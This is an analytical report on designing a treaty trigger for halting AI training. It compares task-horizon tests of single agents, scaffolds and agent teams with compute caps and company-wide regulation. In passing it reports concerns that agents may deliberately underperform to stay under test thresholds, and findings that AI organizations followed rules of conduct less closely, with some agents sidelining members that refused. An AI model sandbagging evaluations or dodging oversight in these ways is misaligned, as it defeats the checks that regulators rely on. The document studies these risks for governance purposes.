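A developer could sell an ordinary scaffold and keep a better one for its own research. Neither the reference test nor the product test would then measure the system that helps build the next model, even though that system matters most to a treaty on AI training. The treaty could require developers to submit their internal scaffolds to inspectors, and it could limit this duty to scaffolds in large-scale use to keep it workable. Anthropic's policy similarly requires its public risk reports to cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

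Some voluntary sharing already happens. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex and access to a "railfree" version of the model. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Access also tends to come with secrecy, which makes tests harder to repeat. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A company would have the same reason to hide a valuable scaffold from a foreign government. An international inspectorate could test the scaffold in confidence, but other states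 could not run the test themselves and would have to trust the inspectors' result.

A duty to submit would work best on companies that mean to comply and whose staff can report violations, and much less well against a government that helps its companies cheat. A scaffold can be a short program that is easy to copy and deny having, and it needs no special building or equipment that inspectors could look for.

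The damage depends on how much a hidden scaffold lengthens a model's horizon. If the horizon is 1.2 times as long as in the reference scaffold, the hidden scaffold hides about a month of progress at the current pace, which a modest safety margin could cover. If it is four times as long, more than seven months of progress are hidden, and a developer could pass every test with a system far above the cutoff.

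## The case for measuring agent teams

A developer doesn't need a secret scaffold to get past a test of single agents, because it can divide a long job among agents that have all passed. The way to close this loophole is to measure the group that does the work. The argument has five premises:

1. The parties want training to halt before AI can do certain long work, such as a month-long research project, whether one agent does it or many.
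2. The treaty tests agents one at a time and requires a halt only when one of them exceeds the cutoff.
3. Some of that work divides into pieces short enough for agents below the cutoff. (Empirical.)
4. Agents can divide the work, join the pieces and correct each other's mistakes well enough for the whole job to succeed. (Empirical.)
5. A team of this kind costs little enough that someone will pay for it. (Empirical.)

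Therefore AI can do the work the parties wanted to prevent while every agent passes its test.

A government could accept the other three premises, which are empirical, and still reject the first. If it mainly fears a model that pursues a hidden plan for weeks, it will care much more about how long one agent can stick to a plan than about how much a hundred agents can produce together.

Under METR's rule against adding up easily divided work, a team that solves a thousand separate one-hour math problems in an afternoon still has a one-hour horizon. Debugging a complex system, at the other extreme, is hard to divide because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. The loophole concerns jobs in between, such as M's 100-hour accounting rewrite, which are too connected to count as many small tasks but loose enough for agents to share. If the parties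 also worry about volume, such as a million one-hour hacking attempts, a horizon is the wrong measure for models, scaffolded systems and teams alike.

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach a task horizon of 27 hours, so a team would have to handle tasks about six times as long to complete a month's work. The web browser and C compiler described in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggest that teams can do this for some well-specified software.

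### General ability from limited agents

The fullest argument for looking at groups of agents is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, would then arrive as one agent that its developer could test. They argue that AGI may instead appear first in a network of agents that each fall well short of it, which they call "patchwork AGI".

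In one example, four agents produce a financial report. The first plans the work and asks the second to search for news and company filings. The third extracts figures from the filings, the fourth writes code to analyze trends, and the first combines the results. None could produce the report alone, because each lacks a skill or tool that another has.

They expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. AI agents also have advantages over human staff, because they can exchange information very quickly and a coordinator can deal directly with every member instead of going through layers of managers.

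A network could become generally capable without anyone noticing, since no developer will have built it as a single product. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for "collective capability signatures", which appear when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They propose, among other methods, tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups can complete. A team's task horizon would be one way to do this, though it would measure only task length. In the financial report example, the group succeeds because its members have different skills, and the job might take a person only a few hours.

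Their paper supports measuring agent teams more than it supports a halt trigger. They warn that general ability may build up gradually, so monitoring would need to follow trends as well as thresholds. Their remedies are mostly rules for the markets in which agents trade services, including automatic limits on agents when benchmark success rates suddenly jump. These limits would restrict deployed agents but not training.

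The hypothesis also depends on single agents staying limited until a network becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' horizons on software tasks below three hours. The best public figure is now nine times that, and if it keeps doubling every few months, one agent may become generally capable before any network does. During a halt, though, models would stop improving while people kept connecting them, so a patchwork of agents would become the more likely route to general capability.

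### Organizations as the thing to evaluate

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making organizations a "first-class evaluation unit". It distinguishes what a model can do, what an agent adds with tools and memory, what a temporary team adds by working together, and what an organization keeps in its shared rules. It defines a persistent organization as one that stores these rules and responsibilities outside its members' own histories, so both can stay in force when every member is replaced.

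They tested this by giving software jobs to new agents that all used the same model and started with empty memories. Without inherited rules, the agents' programs passed 25.4% of the test cases. They passed 34.6% when the agents could read rules that an earlier team had developed, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. The extra gain from enforcement could be anywhere from under 1 point to nearly 16, but the gain over having no rules was clearer, at 9 points or more.

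Two teams with the same model, size and budget can therefore differ because one has a longer history. If inspectors assemble a new team of M for every test, they will understate what M can do in a company that has refined its working rules for a year.

Safety is a second reason to measure agent teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an AI organization as agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. They gave 12 tasks, most of them requests for business advice, to single agents and to organizations built on the same model. The organizations did better on business goals but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations for conduct on a seven-point scale, and 2.27 points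 higher with all refusals excluded.

The transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole problem. When some agents in the simulated consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Shen and colleagues conclude that groups need safety evaluations separate from those of the models inside them. They claim only that the gap exists in some realistic scenarios, and they measured conduct, not task length. Still, a government that wants a halt because it fears misbehaving AI has reason to doubt that a team will behave well just because one agent did.

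*Position* (2026), a paper on behavioral tests for AI, argues that the unit should be the agent in its environment rather than the team. A treaty could combine the two by testing teams in realistic workplaces, but it would have to standardize every element it added.

### Where a scaffold becomes a team

The parties cannot avoid this problem by choosing to measure scaffolded systems, because many scaffolds contain several agents. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such scaffold, Triframe. Before each step, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy and several actor subagents propose actions. Several rater subagents then compare the proposals, and Triframe carries out the highest-rated one. METR has used Triframe to measure GPT-5, so a horizon reported for one model came from several copies of it.

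Published definitions differ on whether Triframe is a team. Shen and colleagues use "agent" for a single language model with a role assigned by a prompt. By that standard, Triframe's advisor, actors and raters are separate agents with a common goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, requires an agent to have its own loop of planning, acting and observing. A rater that gives one opinion and stops has no such loop, so Triframe would probably count as one agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) lists a "multi-agent design" with a planner, an actor and a rater as one of the three scaffolds it compares on a test for AI assistants.

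Commercial products make it even harder to tell a scaffolded system from an agent team. In Claude Code, the main agent can start subagents on its own to search a codebase or plan the next step. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these from "agent teams", whose members share a task list and message each other directly. But some subagents can now message each other too.

Since mid-2026 the model has also been able to design the team. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) reports that Claude can write its own multi-agent harness for the task at hand. An inspector who starts one agent in Claude Code may therefore end up testing dozens. If the treaty covers only single agents, the inspector has to switch this feature off, and the result will understate the capability customers get. An inspector who leaves it on is already measuring a team, whose size the model has set.

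### Five possible boundaries

A ten-day project at Salesforce is a useful test of where a team begins and ends. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe how a system they call an agent reproduced a published result on training AI by reinforcement learning. Its main session resumed 211 times to read its notes, make decisions and write new notes. It handed work to 438 worker sessions, some of which used stronger models than others. A person checked on it once a day.

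The number of agents in the project depends on how they are counted. The researchers described one agent, but counting each session as an agent gives more than 400. The main session lost its working context 47 times and resumed from files, so it could itself count as one agent or as a series of them. A developer could also lower the count by having one copy of the model play several roles in turn.

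A shared goal is closer to what people mean by a team, and all the Salesforce sessions had one. But a worker may know only its own part, and a developer that wanted to hide a team could write instructions that never mention the larger job. Inspectors would have to look for the goal in what the customer ordered. A goal can also be so broad, such as making money, that most of a company's agents share it.

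A shared-memory criterion also fits the Salesforce project, whose sessions communicated through files. But the criterion would exclude agents that only send each other messages, and it could include strangers' agents that happen to edit the same public web page.

A common budget is easier to check. Anthropic's documentation says that a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the provider already has a record of how much the group used. A developer could evade this boundary by opening several accounts or buying finished pieces of the work from another company.

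Requiring a single operator would make it clear whom to hold responsible under the treaty. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organization governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open networks that nobody governs. Only in the first can one organization control the whole system. A single-operator rule would cover the Salesforce project but miss a financial report assembled from four companies' agents. It would also miss networks that nobody planned, which worry Tomašev and colleagues most.

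The most workable definition combines the last two boundaries and counts as a team all the agents that one operator pays for, directly or through suppliers, to complete one ordered job. Inspectors could check much of this from contracts and usage records, but the definition would not cover open networks.

### Size, money and human help

A team has no natural maximum size. The workflows Claude Code writes for itself can run up to 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total, according to Inventive HQ's *Claude Code dynamic workflows*. These limits protect the user's computer and stop runaway loops. They don't mark the point where adding agents stops helping, and another company could write software without them. If the treaty requires measuring the horizon of the best possible team, inspectors can always test a larger one.

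The result also depends on how many tokens the system uses. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that workflows consume meaningfully more tokens than a typical session. But the number of agents is a poor guide to token use. When Du and colleagues gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to teams of eight, the single agent used an average of 3.4 million tokens per run and one team used 45.2 million. Another team of eight, in which a fixed formula instead of the model chose each member's next action, used 4.3 million tokens and delivered nearly as much working software.

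Critics can add that an operator with enough money could make almost any model look capable. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of money, inspectors would have to compare the team with a single agent given the same total budget. Some evidence suggests that a single agent can't always make use of that much. When METR quadrupled the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed.

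Human managers are harder to account for. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours dividing the accounting rewrite into twenty parts and specifying how they fit together, and M's copies do the rest. The engineer may have done the hardest work. In the Salesforce project, the agent referred 25 questions to the person in charge, and there were nine decisions only that person could make. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs for it while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

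If inspectors allow no human help, they measure only what AI can do alone. But they will miss companies whose engineers plan the work and give it to agents that score below the cutoff, and a company facing a halt has a strong incentive to work that way. If inspectors allow a fixed number of human hours, the result will depend on the skill of the person managing the agents.

Measuring agent teams also complicates the human side of the comparison, because METR's completion times come from people working alone. If a job takes one engineer 100 hours, and four engineers working together finish it in 35 hours, using 140 hours of labor in total, its length could be 35, 100 or 140 hours. With a 40-hour cutoff, the job counts as long under the last two measures but not the first. Using one person's time is best, since it puts teams and single agents on the same scale. But it works badly for jobs that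 no one person could do, such as designing a drug, running the trial and getting it approved. Those are the jobs for which a mixed group of agents would matter most.

### Fixing the size and budget

Defenders of the team measure can answer most of these objections by defining a standard test team. The treaty would specify its arrangement, such as one planner, twenty workers and one agent to combine their work, with a total token budget and no human help. Inspectors would put a copy of model M in every role and measure the team's task horizon. The team would then be another reference scaffold, and different inspectors could repeat the test.

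This also removes much of the problem of defining a team. The treaty would set the team size for the test without limiting what customers may run, so nobody could avoid the clause by adding another agent. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a deployment counted as a team. Because one model fills every role in the test, it would be clear which developer must halt.

M reaches 30 hours in the plain scaffold and 120 hours as a team, a factor of four. If every model gained the same factor, the parties could skip the team test and use a 10-hour cutoff for single agents, which would be equivalent to a 40-hour cutoff for teams. At the current pace, either cutoff would start the halt 7.2 months earlier than a 40-hour cutoff for single agents.

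The case for testing teams therefore depends on the factor varying between models or over time. It might well vary, because developers could train some models to delegate and others to work alone. Tomašev and colleagues think that a better system for distributing tasks could suddenly make a network much more capable. If that happened during a halt, single-agent horizons measured in a fixed scaffold would not change, and only a new team test would reveal the jump in capability.

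Such tests would be expensive. To measure a horizon near 120 hours, inspectors need tasks both shorter and longer than that. Thirty tasks averaging 120 hours, with three people timed on each, would take 10,800 hours of skilled work, more than four times what METR's original suite required. Running the AI systems would also cost more. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, so a limit of 16 million tokens per run allows up to 16 billion tokens. If each team run had ten times that budget, the maximum would be 160 billion.

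Measuring a specified team can also understate what larger or richer teams achieve, and it doesn't cover teams that combine several developers' models, organizations with years of accumulated rules, or groups that people manage. As with a reference scaffold, the parties would have to update the specified team as better ones appeared.

Agents could also deliberately underperform in a published arrangement, as they could with any reference scaffold. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just under any fixed threshold, and they recommend measures that are hidden and change over time, as in a financial audit. But a rival government can't repeat a hidden test. Inspectors could keep some of the secrecy and some of the repeatability by drawing the arrangement at random from a large published set just before each test and announcing it afterwards.

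## The case for limiting compute or developers instead

Testers can measure a model's task horizon only after someone has trained it, and then they have to agree on what scaffold or team of agents to test it with. Governments could avoid that argument by capping training compute or by regulating the whole company, whatever models, scaffolds and teams it runs.

### Counting operations

A developer can estimate the size of a training run from its plans. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one adjustable number in the network) for each token of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors can check that estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Neither calculation involves a scaffold, so the hypothetical model M has the same training total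 whether a customer runs it in the plain scaffold, with a 30-hour task horizon, or in the team, with a 120-hour one.

Compute is also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the most regulable input to AI, because outsiders can detect and count it, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists similar strengths, though it advises against using training compute alone.

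### The MIRI draft agreement

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a full treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would administer three limits on training.

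| Operations in one training run | Rule above this level | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips | Time on 700,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run in advance and may monitor it | 7.3 days | 14 seconds |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 2.4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training, apart from authorized exceptions | 2 years | 24 minutes |

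The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. The times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 700,000 H100s is roughly equivalent to the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its operator could in principle pass the cap in under half an hour, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

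The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and house it in a declared facility. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could install cameras in the facilities, measure power use and rerun declared jobs. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

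Smaller clusters are the weak point. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the cap in 12 days. Monitoring would also have to include cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, these companies often rent out enough chips at short notice for a run of about 10²⁴ operations.

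Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. This is a serious objection to a horizon trigger, because by the time inspectors find that M has passed a 40-hour cutoff, M's weights already exist and someone may have copied them. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, whereas it can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts.

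Acting early requires a very low cap. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The draft would therefore stop frontier training on the first day, while a horizon trigger would let it continue until AI reached an agreed level. A government that wanted to wait could propose a higher cap, but it would have to guess how many operations correspond to a 40-hour horizon. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that even 10²⁴ is a gamble, since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

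Any fixed compute cap also permits more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nevertheless kept the original limits. The draft relies on a separate ban on research into better training methods, and it probably needs one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that limiting developers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the past advances it catalogued. A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count.

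### A pause that depends on tests

The MIRI draft still includes some capability testing. The agency can demand copies of the partly trained model during an approved run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue.

This clause raises the choice of unit again. A partly trained model may look harmless in a plain scaffold and worrying as a team of 22 copies, and the draft leaves the details of monitoring to a later annex. The same problem affects the agency's reviews of finished models, which it would use to revise the compute limits. Scher and colleagues note that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on an important test. It is also unclear whether their research ban covers scaffolds. Their definition of the methods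 used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, but their commentary extends the ban to better algorithms for running trained models (inference).

Choosing the wrong unit would do less damage under a compute limit than under a horizon trigger, because a run still could not exceed 10²⁴ operations. But the United States and China could each veto the agency's decisions. If the agency paused an American company's run because of a test on a team of agents, the United States could object that the model was safe by itself and overturn the order.

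### Models that already exist

A training cap doesn't stop anyone from running existing models in larger teams. The MIRI draft explicitly lets people keep using models that predate it, so M's 120-hour team would remain legal, as would any better team a customer built later. The number of such models is growing. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

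Existing compute rules have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared them and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. It concludes that compute thresholds are useful for picking out models that may be highly capable, but don't govern what happens after training.

The MIRI team has two replies. First, the draft limits further training of old models to 10²³ operations. This limit is tighter for models originally trained with more compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 1% of the original compute, so it would allow most ordinary fine-tuning. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, it is only 0.02%.

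The second reply is that governments should act before existing models become dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They say that if such a model did exist, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

That second reply is weaker now, because public models' horizons have since grown from about two hours to as many as 27. Today's models may still be safe enough to leave in use, but a government would want to check that before signing. It would have to test the models in teams, because the agreement would leave those teams unrestricted.

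### Limits on inference

Governments could cap inference as well. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives example limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for inference. The inference limit equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that a measure of performance should include inference, since developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. It cites a figure that inference reportedly uses about four times as much compute as training, so a training cap would miss about four-fifths of the total.

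A general cap on compute would also restrict ordinary use. A chatbot that answers short questions for millions of people can use as much compute as thousands of agents working on one project, and a limit on total compute would apply equally to both. The cap would probably cause shortages quickly, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

A compute cap would also become less effective at limiting agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times. If both rates continued, a fixed amount of compute would support about 1.8 times as much agent work each year as the year before.

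Supporters of a cap can reply that it should apply to each job instead of the total. Each of the chatbot's short conversations would then fall far below the cap, while a large team's job would not. But inspectors would have to know which requests belonged to the same job, which raises the same problem as defining an agent team.

Monitoring chips would not solve this. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not train them. Agents mostly exchange text, which needs very little bandwidth, so a large team of agents could still work under that restriction. Scher and colleagues also concede that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

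### Duties on the whole company

Regulating the developer would cover inference without capping it. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI. The rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it tests models, guards secrets and uses AI internally.

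They argue that models are a poor target because abilities increasingly come from scaffolds and from compute used while the model runs. They ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have escaped a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball adds that future models may keep learning after release, which would leave no finished model to measure.

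Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that compute is as easy to count as it looks. If one model writes training text for another, regulators must decide whether to count the compute used to produce the text. They also need a rule for runs that fail and restart. A treaty could settle these questions in an annex before training starts, so they seem less serious than a dispute over a scaffold that appears after training.

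If the duty applied to the whole company, M's developer would have to disclose, at regular intervals, major new capabilities in any model or system it trains, stores or deploys, and report important decisions in between. These disclosures would cover the 45-hour scaffold, the 120-hour team and any better scaffold the company kept for its own research. Nobody would need to decide whether the team was a new model. But inspectors would still depend on the company's honesty, as they would under a duty to submit hidden scaffolds.

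Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. A horizon trigger has this problem, but the spending trigger avoids it because it covers any company that spends more than $1 billion, whatever its tests show.

But high spending is not a sign of danger. Governments could use it to decide which developers to watch, but not when to make them stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle what duties those developers would have, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant oversight that nuclear plants receive. A halt agreement would need another condition for stopping. If that condition were a task horizon, the parties would again have to choose which of the developer's systems to measure.

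A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. A spending threshold works better within a country than between rival countries, because a billion dollars pays for more engineers in some countries than in others, and a government could hide a military laboratory's budget more easily than a large data center.

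Their hybrid version looks more practical for a treaty. It would cover every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and regulate the whole company. California's SB 53 has a similar structure.

### Teams that customers assemble

Suppose a bank builds an agent team in which M plans the work, a rival company's model writes the code, and a model with published weights checks it on the bank's own chips. No developer made this team. M's developer sees only the planning requests, its rival sees only the coding requests, and neither sees the checking. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers spending on activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models, so the bank would not count as a developer and could spend $2 billion a year running agents without coming under the rules.

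Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies to build and control most of the widely deployed systems for the foreseeable future. They don't propose regulating developers as the only safeguard. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond those companies.

A treaty could extend the duty to any organization that spends more than a set amount on running agents. That would cover the bank, but also many hospitals, retailers and government departments that use agents for routine work, so the amount would have to be high. Chip monitoring would help a little. If the bank's own cluster exceeded 16 H100s, it would have to be in a declared facility, so inspectors would at least know about it.

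## How much the scaffold changes the measured result

How much a better scaffold lengthens a fixed model's task horizon affects how large a safety margin should be, how fair a reference scaffold is and how much harm a hidden scaffold could do. Researchers have tested this by changing the software or the budget while keeping the model the same, and their results seem to conflict. In one comparison, the developers' own coding products did no better than METR's general scaffolds. In another, one model scored below 40% with one scaffold and above 98% with a second.

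### Coding products on METR's tasks

METR's February 2026 comparison is the closest to what a treaty would need, because METR measured horizons instead of test scores. It had already measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, its simple loop, and for GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe. A METR researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, giving each model the same token budget per attempt in both of its scaffolds (8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5).

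To see whether the differences exceeded chance, the researcher drew bootstrap samples from the original results at random, with repeats, and recalculated both horizons for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards METR's own scaffold. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A tie like this doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because the percentages show which one is probably better but not how large the difference could be. Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison had a standard error of 0.4 doublings. A tie would then be compatible, at the 95% level, with a horizon in Claude Code anywhere from 42% shorter to 72% longer than in ReAct. A difference at either end of that range could decide whether a model passes a 40-hour cutoff. A fourfold gain, however, would almost certainly have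 shown up.

The transcripts suggest why the products did not perform better. Their prompts are longer than ReAct's and tell the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noted at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and it used most of the queries in an automated script that did not print the results. The researcher thought that small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might moderately improve both products.

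METR also saw no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. But these are all 2025 models. Opus 4.5's horizon was just under five hours, while the best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested in November 2026 reach 27 hours.

Other testers did find that Opus 4.5 performed better in Claude Code. It solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in a standardized scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Both findings can be right, because METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on METR's own tasks, while the other testers compared it with SEAL on software repairs.

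### Memory in a set of puzzle games

The largest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

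OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced dropping with compaction, in which the model's software summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepts the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings that any customer can switch on acceptable, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thinks clear reporting of settings and cost is enough.

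That distinction matters because a scaffold can also raise a score by containing the answer. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. If the parties to a treaty agreed on a class of permitted scaffolds, they could adopt Chollet's rule almost unchanged.

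Where it can, ARC Prize now reports one result with a standard harness and another with a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. These headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the gaps at matched settings are more informative.

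| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The gap falls from 60 points at medium effort to 36 at maximum. The adapter also costs less in every row, so extra spending doesn't explain its higher scores. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again and takes more actions, each of which costs money. Under a shared token cap, a harness that discards reasoning would therefore use part of the allowance on repeated work.

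Inspectors who had frozen the standard harness as their reference scaffold in early 2026 would have missed most of this, because newer models depended on a feature that the harness's designers had left out. The harness was simple and public, and it nominally treated every developer alike, all qualities a treaty would look for.

### Three scaffolds on assistant questions

Starace varied both the scaffold and the model on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each of three scaffolds. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second had a planner, an actor and a rater, and in the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

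On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in its worst scaffold, ReAct, and 84% in its best, the one with a rater. The gap between best and worst scaffolds was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scaffold with a rater clearly beat ReAct for the Anthropic models on these questions but not for the other two, so an inspectorate that chose its scaffold by testing Claude could choose badly for Gemini.

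The 28-point gap for Opus is less certain because a fault in Anthropic's API ruined many runs, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those runs are excluded and 14 points if they count as failures. The larger figure is the better estimate if the fault affected runs at random, but it may have affected some questions more than others.

ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Those two scaffolds shared the same tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so nearly all of the gap is between scaffolds with different tools. The study shows that the scaffold as a whole can greatly change Opus's results, but it does not show whether planning and rating caused the difference. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, though most people would turn it on for hard work.

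### From score gains to horizon gains

A treaty cutoff is in hours, while most scaffold studies report percentage points. The logistic curve that defines the horizon can convert one into the other, provided the scaffold raises success on short and long tasks alike, so that the slope b stays the same. If a better scaffold raises the success rate at some fixed task length from p₁ to p₂, the horizon changes by this factor:

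h₂ / h₁ = 2^((ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))) / b)

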